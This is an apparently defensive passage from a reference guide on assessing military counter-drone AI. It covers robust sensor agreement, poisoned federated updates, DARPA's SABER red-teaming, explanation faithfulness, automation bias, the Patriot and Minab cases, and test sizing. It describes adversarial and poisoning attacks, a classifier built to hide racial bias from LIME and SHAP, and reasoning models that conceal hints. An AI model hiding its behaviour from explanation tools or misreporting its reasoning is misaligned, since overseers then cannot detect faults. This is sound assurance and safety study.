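Reaching agreement takes at least four posts if one is captured and seven if two are, so six posts can tolerate only one. The base's operating conditions allow for one captured post and require at least four in contact, which meets this minimum but leaves no margin when only four remain. If messages arrive on time, signatures reduce the number of posts needed, because a post that signs two different values can be detected. Signatures do not detect a captured post that sends the same false value to every other post. Agreement also does not make a value true, since six honest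 posts can all be fooled by the same decoy and agree on its height.

### Federated learning under attack

Robust aggregation can also protect federated learning, where the server combines model updates instead of height reports. Suppose five honest posts send changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for one parameter, and a captured post sends −1. The average is about −0.15, which moves the parameter the wrong way, but the median is still 0.02.

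A careful attacker would send −0.01 instead, close enough to the honest values to look normal. Small changes like this to a million parameters can together shift the model a long way. Honest updates also vary. A post beside a road learns from different sounds than one beside a wood, so its update may look like an attack, and a strict filter would remove what the model most needs to learn from that site.

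Protecting privacy can make planted data harder to detect. Secure aggregation, the imperfect privacy protection that the Purdue researchers studied, gives the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compute a median or detect the captured post's −1. On a base where every post belongs to the same unit, commanders might reasonably give up some privacy to inspect the updates. A coalition whose members will not share recordings has a harder choice, and should at least test each new shared model on data that no member supplied through the network.

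### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was running by 2020, when Shipp and colleagues counted it among the successes of defence research in this area. *White paper* (2026), which discusses how civilian research could move into defence, describes GARD as work on methods for evaluating attacks on vision and autonomy systems. Those methods helped researchers compare attacks and defences, but did not show how a fielded system would fare. *SABER*, DARPA's page on the later programme, still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

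SABER is meant to reduce that uncertainty by building a team of attackers, called a red team, and letting it loose on systems that the forces could deploy within one to three years. Bastian's plan of March 2025 covers 24 months and two exercises of nine months each. In one, the red team tries to slow a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The team may combine physical objects, attacks on models, intrusion into computers and electronic warfare. It measures success by

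R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. The R here has nothing to do with the certified radius. Bastian sets goals of 10, 20 and 40 per cent above the first experiment's score.

An assessor who receives such a score should ask for its parts, because the score can rise even when the attack does no more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, an attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 40 per cent of normal, T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. Then R is 2.5. If the team later makes the same attack in half the time and for two-thirds of the cost, R rises by 41 per cent, to about 3.5. The definition is also unclear for drones. Bastian lists the mission failure rate as the performance figure under attack, but the formula makes sense only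 with the success rate, because a more effective attack would raise the failure rate, and therefore P, and so lower the score.

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a contract under the programme on 1 February 2026, according to a notice reprinted in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) values the contract at $3.9 million. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. None of these documents includes test results. If the 24 months began with the BAE award, the ground-vehicle exercise would fall between June 2026 and February 2027, after four months of preparation, and the drone exercise would end around November 2027.

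Results may also stay out of public view. SABER is classified at the secret level, and according to its FAQ, contractors must get DARPA's approval before publishing anything. An assessor with a clearance may be able to get results that are unavailable to a university researcher.

The results will still leave gaps for a system like the base. The FAQ tells bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently, although DARPA might experiment with interaction, and it excludes cyber-attacks on the defenders' command posts. The exercises will therefore probably not cover a chain of events like the cut-link case. The programme does plan to test four things relevant to the base: poisoned data pipelines, attacks on several sensors at once, how easily defenders can detect an attack, and how attacks affect a supervising person's decisions. Its scope includes passing findings to the defending teams,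 but not otherwise improving the defences.

### Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

Suppliers sometimes argue that adversarial attacks pose little threat outside the laboratory, and there is some evidence for this. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. A misleading patch that works in a clear, close photograph must also work at different distances and angles, through dust, and on thermal images. Attacks on training can be just as fragile. Shipp and colleagues cite work in which simple changes to the training procedure made earlier poisoned examples ineffective.

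None of this shows that attacks fail in the field. According to Bastian's slides, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, but this is mainly because operational red-teaming of AI does not exist. Successful attacks by armed forces would also be unlikely to appear in a journal.

In one of the few outdoor tests, changes of distance and angle only modestly weakened an attack on an image classifier. Bastian cites this 2017 paper by Eykholt and colleagues, who put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in about 85 per cent of the video frames taken from a moving car. The attackers knew the model, and the car was not on a battlefield.

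The argument is weakest for decoys, camouflage and false radio signals. These need no access to a model's parameters, and armies used them long before machine learning. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews and a workshop, concludes that military AI does not create fundamentally new vulnerabilities, but that the consequences differ once forces depend on it. A supplier who dismisses sticker attacks as unrealistic has therefore not addressed decoys, camouflage and false radio signals, which are the cheapest attacks on the base.

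Even an unreliable attack may be good enough for an enemy who can repeat it. The threat model for the base allows twenty decoys. If each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If an assurance case relies on weather, distance or a second sensor to defeat an attack, the assessor should ask for trials under those conditions, with the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge reported alongside the success rate. *White paper* suggests finding candidates for such trials by adapting software that searches simulations for driving failures so that it looks for failures under jamming or spoofing. The proposal has no military results yet, and a simulator can only find attacks that its physics allows.

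## Giving operators explanations they can use in the time they have

Several safeguards described so far depend on the operator, who has to settle disagreements between sources and confirm any target that could be a friendly drone. She can do this only if her screen shows the information she needs and she has time to take it in.

### The time budget

A drone detected 2 kilometres from the base and flying towards it at 40 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. The base example divides those 50 seconds as follows.

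| Step (illustrative) | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Sensors and models track and classify the aircraft | 15 |
| The interceptor flies to it | 15 |
| A person decides | 20 |

The operator has at most 20 seconds, because if she used all of them the interceptor would meet the drone directly over the base. Requiring the launcher to fire before the drone comes within 800 metres moves that meeting point out to 200 metres and cuts her time to 15 seconds, as in the original example. If three drones arrive together, she has under 7 seconds for each without the rule and 5 with it.

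An adult reads roughly four words a second. If the operator has 5 seconds and needs one to notice a track and another to press a button, she has time to read about twelve words. That is too little time for a paragraph of reasons or a chart of twenty inputs, but enough for "Drone 1 lost contact 35 seconds ago and could be here". In the cut-link case, that message would probably have stopped her from firing at the returning drone. No explanation of the two labelling models would have included it, because neither model receives the state of the radio links as an input.

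Designers can test each item they want to put on the screen by naming a decision it would change within 5 seconds. Longer explanations are still useful when people have more time, such as a commander who has minutes to set limits for the night or an engineer who has days to investigate a false alarm.

Earlier detection helps more than a better display. If the posts picked up the drone 400 metres farther out, the operator would have 25 seconds instead of 15. A drone that no sensor detects leaves her no time. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. An Army review, described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), found that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before impact. Loudspeakers had announced an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier.

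### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. A post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation that describes the output of a model nobody can follow in this way.

The base's software for merging the sound and image labels could be interpretable. Suppose it gives a track 2 points if the post labels it an attack drone, 2 if the camera model does, and 1 if the track is heading straight for the base. The software subtracts 4 if a friendly drone that has lost contact could be there, and recommends firing at 4 points or more. In the cut-link case, Drone 1 would score 2 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 1, so the software would not recommend firing. An operator who has trained with this rule can redo the sum in her head, and testers can check all sixteen combinations of its four conditions.

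Nobody can write a points system for raw sound, for the reasons given at the start of this reference. Engineers can put an interpretable rule on top of learned models, but the labels that feed the rule stay opaque. If both models mislabel a bird flying at the base, the operator can follow the sum and still reach the wrong answer.

Post-hoc methods try to explain the labels themselves. Some colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. Others show the training recording most similar to the new one, or the smallest change to the input that would have changed the label. The most common method for estimating how much each input contributed to the output uses Shapley values.

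### Shapley values and their cost

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, they divide its score among its inputs.

Suppose the model in Post 3 uses three inputs: motor sound, speed and height. It gives the returning Drone 1 a score of 0.80 for "attack drone". Engineers then rerun the model, replacing some inputs with typical values from harmless aircraft.

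| Inputs kept (illustrative) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Motor | 0.20 |
| Speed | 0.20 |
| Height | 0.20 |
| Motor and speed | 0.40 |
| Motor and height | 0.30 |
| Speed and height | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.80 |

They then add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the score rises when each one arrives. In the order motor, speed, height, adding speed raises the score from 0.20 to 0.40, a gain of 0.20. In the order motor, height, speed, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.50. Across all six orders, the gains from speed are 0.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Their average, 0.30, is the Shapley value of speed. Height gets 0.25 and the motor 0.15, and the three values add up to 0.70, the difference between 0.80 and 0.10. In general, the value of input i among n inputs is

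φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs.

The result gives the operator little help. It shows that the model applied the label "attack drone" mainly because the aircraft was fast and low. That explanation is accurate, and it sounds like a good reason to fire. But Drone 1 was also fast and low, because it flies that way when it loses its link, so an accurate explanation can make a wrong label more convincing.

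Exact Shapley values also take too long to compute. A model with n inputs needs 2ⁿ runs, one for each set of inputs. That is 8 runs for three inputs and 1,048,576 for twenty, which would take about 17 minutes at one millisecond per run. Engineers usually estimate the values instead, by sampling some of the orders in which inputs can be added. A thousand random orders of twenty inputs still take about 20,000 runs, or 20 seconds.

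Rui Wang, Xiaoqian Wang and David Inouye reduced this computation in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, a 2021 paper listed among the publications of Purdue University's assured-autonomy project. They built a network from small modules that each take only a few inputs and calculate their Shapley values while producing an output. With twenty inputs in five modules of four, a layer needs 5 × 2⁴ = 80 small calculations. When the network only adds up the modules' outputs, the explanation is exact, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values.

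A network with only one such layer cannot represent a connection between inputs that never share a module. In the example, speed and height together raise the score far more than the sum of their separate effects, and a network that kept them in separate modules could not learn this. Wang, Wang and Inouye therefore also stacked several layers. The stacked networks' values still add up to the change in the score, and a missing input still gets a value of zero, but the values may no longer be exact Shapley values. Engineers also have to choose this design before training, so they cannot apply it to the models the base already has.

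### When an explanation misrepresents the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, but people tend to judge explanations by whether they sound sensible. For example, if the camera model labels a drone correctly because of a watermark on its training images, a picture that highlights the rotors will look convincing but be unfaithful.

To calculate Shapley values, engineers remove an input by replacing it with a typical value. This may produce a combination that never occurs, such as a fast aircraft with the motor sound of a hovering one, and the model's output on it may be a poor guide to its output on real inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that relied on race for real records but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial inputs that two popular explanation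 methods create. The explanations then showed little sign of the bias. A supplier could use the same technique to hide a model's dependence on something it should not use.

Written explanations can persuade operators while omitting the real cause of a recommendation. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that language models produce articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, which can make operators defer to them too readily. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, one model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and another 39 per cent. Those models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ today, but an assessor can repeat the method on the system under review.

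Testers have several ways to check faithfulness.

- They change the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and lowest. Changing the highest should move the score more.
- They replace the model's trained parameters with random ones. The explanation should change completely. When Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), some methods went on producing nearly the same pictures.
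- They train a copy of the model on data with a planted shortcut, such as a faint hum added to every recording of an attack drone, and see whether the explanation reveals that the copy relies on it.
- They repeat the calculation on nearly identical inputs. If the label stays the same and the explanation changes a great deal, the operator should not rely on it.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead an operator who misreads it. In the example, replacing speed alone lowers the score by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30, but speed's Shapley value is 0.30 because it averages speed's contribution over all orders of adding the features. An operator might easily mistake the Shapley value for the effect of removing speed from this track.

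### Do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments on civilian tasks have been discouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge beer and book reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement over showing the AI's confidence, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether right or wrong.

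Simplicity did not solve the problem either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better than those who could not, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Unusual cases matter most on the base, where the operator is there to catch the unusual track.

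In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. The equivalent on the base would be a reason the operator can check at a glance, such as "Post 4 should have heard this aircraft and did not", rather than "Rotor texture, 0.31".

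*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Few of these experiments resembled air defence, where the operator has special training and seconds to decide, so they cannot provide an error rate for the base. But they are a reason to require evidence from any supplier who claims that explanations make the operator safer.

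A trial that reports only overall accuracy can conceal the harm. Suppose 80 per cent of recommendations in an exercise are right.

| Operators' behaviour (illustrative) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a right recommendation | 90% | 97% |
| Accept a wrong recommendation | 60% | 80% |
| Make the right decision overall | 80% | 82% |

The explanations raise overall accuracy by about 2 points but reduce the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch from 40 to 20 per cent. Because the assurance case relies on operators to catch wrong recommendations, the explanations have made them less useful as a safeguard.

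### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. People can also trust a machine too little, and an operator who has seen twenty false alarms for every real drone may have good reason to. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) uses "automation bias" for both errors, but most researchers call trusting too little "algorithm aversion". More than half of the articles it reviews on trust in autonomous weapons are position papers, which suggests that little of this literature measures what operators do.

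The largest experiment on the subject in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an algorithm, and the researchers varied how competent they made the adviser sound. They also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

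People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected people's choices. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know.

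This suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than no course. The experiment does not prove that, because the researchers measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it at random. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, without a crew's training or responsibility for a real aircraft. An armed force could settle the question for its own system by testing operators before and after the course.

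### The Patriot cases of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, but no one was killed.

The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. As the aircraft descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were very broad and covered missiles from around the world, although designers could have based them on what Iraq was known to possess. The Tornado did not answer the battery's request for identification, and the inquiry thought its transponder had probably failed. The battery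 also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider airspace picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide, four times as long as the base's operator had. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. An explanation of the label would have listed the Tornado's speed and descent, which matched the criteria, but the crew needed the air picture and a reason to doubt those criteria.

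In a 2005 report, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortcomings in the Patriot's performance. The system's identification equipment performed poorly, it was poorly linked to other sources of information about the airspace, and it operated in a largely automatic way that crews learned to trust. This suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The board noted that with so many chances for error, even a very rare mistake could kill someone. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

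### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran operation

The Patriot crew acted on a wrong label without the information that could have shown the mistake. The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raises the same problem at a much larger scale.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, picked out the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed weapons and routes. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in a public video that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that people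 would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. These officials' statements establish what the software was for, but not how closely anyone reviewed its output.

The role of Claude, the language model Anthropic supplied for use within Maven, is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* states that Claude does not directly create targets. The two descriptions may be compatible if Claude summarised documents while other parts of Maven proposed the targets, but no public document settles the question.

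On the first morning, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The building had belonged to the neighboring Revolutionary Guard base until the authorities fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

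#### Findings

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report* on the partisan site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". In both accounts, the mission faults the verification of the target. It did not find that the Americans knew the building was a school and attacked it for that reason.

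The Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said that the military's first two assessments had indicated American responsibility within a week. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. An official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace it.

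#### Accounts from unnamed officials

Most public information about the cause comes from anonymous sources, but several reports agree on the central point. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. The database continued to list the building as a military facility. CNN's sources also said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date, for the sake of "expediency". If so, the system gave people a useful explanation and they set it aside.

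The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the unpublished inquiry. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence in its classification as a military site stayed high throughout. Planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm reduction team from ten people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the site. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated information.

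#### The dispute over AI's role

Some evidence suggests that AI was not to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance. They argued that software comparing old and new satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Bloomberg reports that the company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

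Nothing published shows that software chose the school independently. The claim that reviewers relied too heavily on Maven, which would be automation bias, is plausible, but it comes from unnamed sources describing a document that nobody outside the government can check. There is better evidence that the human reviews failed, because accounts that differ on Maven all describe reviewers working from the same wrong record.

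Five reviews would be much weaker than they appear if all five reviewers relied on the same record and had no other source. If each reviewer missed a wrong target one time in ten, and their errors were independent, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. With only the shared record, all five would miss it every time the record was wrong.

### Is supervision at machine speed only nominal?

Critics argue that a person who approves machine recommendations too quickly to examine them does not control the outcome, even if the procedure requires their approval. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing before a human rights commission of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one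 person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. She said the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it.

This criticism applies to the base, where an operator with three tracks and 5 seconds for each can reject a recommendation only when something on the screen is obviously wrong. The operator who approves it also remains formally responsible, so a nominal check can shift blame onto someone who had no real chance to prevent the error.

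The usual reply is that people can exercise their judgement earlier, by deciding where, when and against what the machine may act. The American weapons directive permits this, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human decision about every shot. On the base, the commander could allow saturation mode only from 02:00 to 04:00, only for aircraft approaching from the north, and only while all friendly drones are on the ground. Setting these limits takes ten minutes and can be done when no attack is under way. The limits would also protect the surveillance drones more reliably than an operator could, because the drones would be on the ground whenever the mode was active.

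Judgements made in advance depend on the situation staying as people expected. The Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles and the classification of the building in Minab were both judgements of this kind. Both were wrong by the time anyone fired, and nothing prompted the people who relied on them to reconsider. Limits set in advance therefore need an expiry time and a named person who checks the facts behind them. If the commander's rule assumes that no medical helicopter flies before 04:00, someone has to confirm that every night.

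An assurance case should state which of the two judgements it relies on for each hazard. If it relies on limits, the assessor needs evidence that the limits are correct and that the system stays within them. If it relies on the operator, the assessor needs evidence that the operator can intervene, which a stop button alone does not provide.

### Measuring whether an operator can intervene

To stop a wrong engagement, the operator needs information that reveals the error, she has to recognise it and decide to stop, and her command has to take effect in time. The probability that she succeeds is

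P(I) × P(R | I) × P(T | I and R),

where I means that the information is available, R that she recognises the error and decides to stop, and T that the command works in time. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the result is about 0.43. An assurance case that treats the operator as a reliable safeguard would be wrong more than half the time. Each term needs its own test.

| Term | How testers can measure it |
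|---|---|
| Information | Show experienced operators recorded screens with planted errors and no time limit. Count how many errors they can identify. |
| Recognition | Plant the same kinds of error in live exercises, with realistic numbers of tracks. Count how many of the identifiable ones operators stop. |
| Timing | Measure the delay from the decision until the launcher stops, including when the enemy jams the network or the network-defence agent isolates the console. |

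The untimed test takes little effort and is worth doing first. If experts with unlimited time cannot find the error on the screen, as none could have in the cut-link case, neither training nor more time will help, and the engineers have to supply more information.

Exercises usually overstate how well operators catch errors. If one recommendation in five is wrong, operators learn to expect errors and look for them. In service, they may go weeks without a wrong recommendation and stop looking. Testers should therefore include some long shifts with one or two planted errors, without announcing which ones. They also need many trials, since even if operators catch all 30 planted errors, their miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

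Testers should report the slowest responses as well as the average. Suppose the launcher in saturation mode fires 3 seconds after it selects a target, while the operator takes 1 second to notice the selection, 2 to judge it and half a second to send the stop command. Her command would arrive half a second too late to stop that shot, so she could prevent only the next one. Engineers could delay each shot or use an interceptor that accepts an abort command during its 15-second flight. The abort command would give her far more time than any improvement to the display, but the enemy could try to forge it.

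Testers should repeat the exercise with one, three and five tracks, because performance may collapse between one load and the next. They should also compare the operator and machine working together with the machine alone, and with the same team when the explanations are switched off. If switching them off changes nothing, the explanations are using screen space without helping the operator. Questionnaires about trust and workload can help engineers find out why a crew struggled, but engineers should not treat an operator's confidence that she could stop the launcher as evidence that she can.

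Once the system is in service, its logs provide further evidence. If an operator has approved all of the last 500 recommendations and tests suggest that 2 per cent are wrong, she has probably approved about ten wrong ones. If her typical approval takes 1.5 seconds and the display takes 4 seconds to read, she is approving most recommendations without reading the full display.

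## Testing before the system is fielded

Tests of the operator measure how often she catches a wrong recommendation. Testers also need to know how often the system produces one and in which conditions, and whether results from a simulator or a quiet test range would hold in an attack.

The main American guidance on testing before fielding is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing comes later, with ordinary crews in realistic conditions, and follows separate procedures in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

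The guidebook is for systems that act physically and independently, so it does not appear to cover the network-defence agent considered alone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is a more natural source of guidance on the agent. A team testing the whole base would need both guidebooks.

### Fifteen difficulties and the methods for them

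The Department of Defense lists two overarching difficulties in the September guidebook. Testing has to continue after delivery, throughout the system's life, and the system runs a continuous loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, in which a small early error can grow. The department also lists thirteen specific difficulties. Four concern what testers have to work with: requirements, infrastructure, staff and data. Five concern the system: opaque components, learning after deployment, exploitable weaknesses, teamwork with people, and integration with other systems. The other four are safety, ethics, changing missions, and testing under enough conditions.

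Requirements can contradict each other, which causes problems before anyone runs a test. The Department gives the example of a robot arm that must not touch objects but must also grasp a tool. The base could easily end up with similarly conflicting rules, such as "never fire at an aircraft that might be friendly" and "always fire before an attack drone comes within 800 metres". When a track could be either a friendly aircraft or an attack drone, no test can show that the base meets both rules.

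The table gives some of the recommended methods, with the argument for each and its main weakness.

| Method | Argument for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testers help to write the requirements | They can spot contradictory or untestable demands before the design is fixed | Few people know both testing and autonomy |
| Recording the system's internal states | Engineers can trace a failure to a sensor, the training data or the code | The records may still not explain a learned model |
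| Failure path testing | Testers deliberately cause lost links, bad inputs and full memory | Nobody can list every path to a failure |
| Surrogate platforms | The software flies on a cheap aircraft before an expensive one | The cheap aircraft may behave differently |
| Code isolation | A change to non-critical software needs only a small retest | It needs a modular design from the start |
| Performance growth curves | Failures plotted over time show whether the system is improving | Most such models ignore changes in the environment |

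The Department's guidebook matches each method to the difficulties it addresses. Trials that mix live and simulated elements address fourteen of the fifteen difficulties, while formal verification addresses only four. These counts measure how widely a method applies, not how well it works. The Department supports the methods mostly with reasoning and practitioners' experience, and does not claim that they are sufficient. It planned to add case studies in a later edition. An assessor can therefore use the guidebook to find gaps in a test plan, but a supplier's having followed it does not show that the system is safe.

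### From component tests to a real crew

The most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many situations, so tests with broader coverage are usually less realistic. The Department of Defense therefore recommends combining several kinds of test. For the base, they might run in the following order.

| Stage | What is real | Question for the base |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | One model, with stored recordings | How often does the post model mislabel a drone returning without its link? |
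| Fast simulation | The decision software | In which of 100,000 simulated attacks does the base fail? |
| Processor-in-the-loop test | The software on the base's own computers, in real time | Does a track still arrive within 15 seconds when five drones attack? |
| Operator-in-the-loop test | The computers and a person | Can she stop a wrong engagement? |
| Mixed live and simulated trial | The posts, drones, launcher and crew, with simulated attackers | Do the parts work together in an attack too large to stage? |
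| Live developmental test | Everything, on a closed range | Do real flights match the predictions? |
| Operational test | Everything, with an ordinary unit on exercise | Can the unit defend itself without the supplier's help? |

The mixed trials are usually called live, virtual and constructive testing. In live elements, real people use real equipment. In virtual elements, real people use simulated equipment, and in constructive elements both are simulated. At the base, a real operator might see one real drone and nineteen simulated ones on her screen. The launcher would carry inert interceptors, because a simulated attacker can still trigger a real launch.

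The stages work best as a loop. Suppose fast simulation shows that the base nearly always succeeds in clear air and nearly always fails in thick fog. The team would learn little from live flights in either, so it should make its 40 flights in light haze, where the simulated results are mixed. If the live results differ from the simulation, the team looks for the wrong assumption, corrects the model and reruns the earlier simulations. It then adds another component or a harder scenario.

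The team can also change the hardware in steps. The Department describes a progression from simulated flight to small uncrewed aircraft, then a modified fighter, and then the final aircraft. This lets engineers find software faults before they test on aircraft that are expensive to lose. The final aircraft still needs its own tests, because camera software that works on a slow hobby drone might fail on a surveillance drone whose engine shakes the lens.

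The soldiers who will use the base should run the operational test, with their own radios and their usual number of staff. Test engineers know which display to distrust and when to restart a computer, so a test they run can miss a problem that a tired crew would meet on its first night. The test team should measure the crew's ability to intervene as described earlier, and record the models' scores, the status of every friendly mark and the time of every message. Without those records, the team cannot tell whether an interceptor hit the right drone for the right reasons or through a lucky mistake.

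### How many trials are enough

Suppose the base must cause an unintended engagement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that it does. If the true rate p were exactly 0.001, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) = 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

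If one failure occurs, the team has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 4,740 trials. Planning for a failure or two costs more trials, but it makes the test fairer to a good system. The last column below assumes a system ten times better than the requirement.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
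|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for no failures, sees one, and then continues to 4,740 trials, it has given the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. The Department of Defense recommends sequential testing, among other methods, in which each result helps decide what comes next. This is sound if the team fixes the stopping rules in advance and accounts for them in the calculation.

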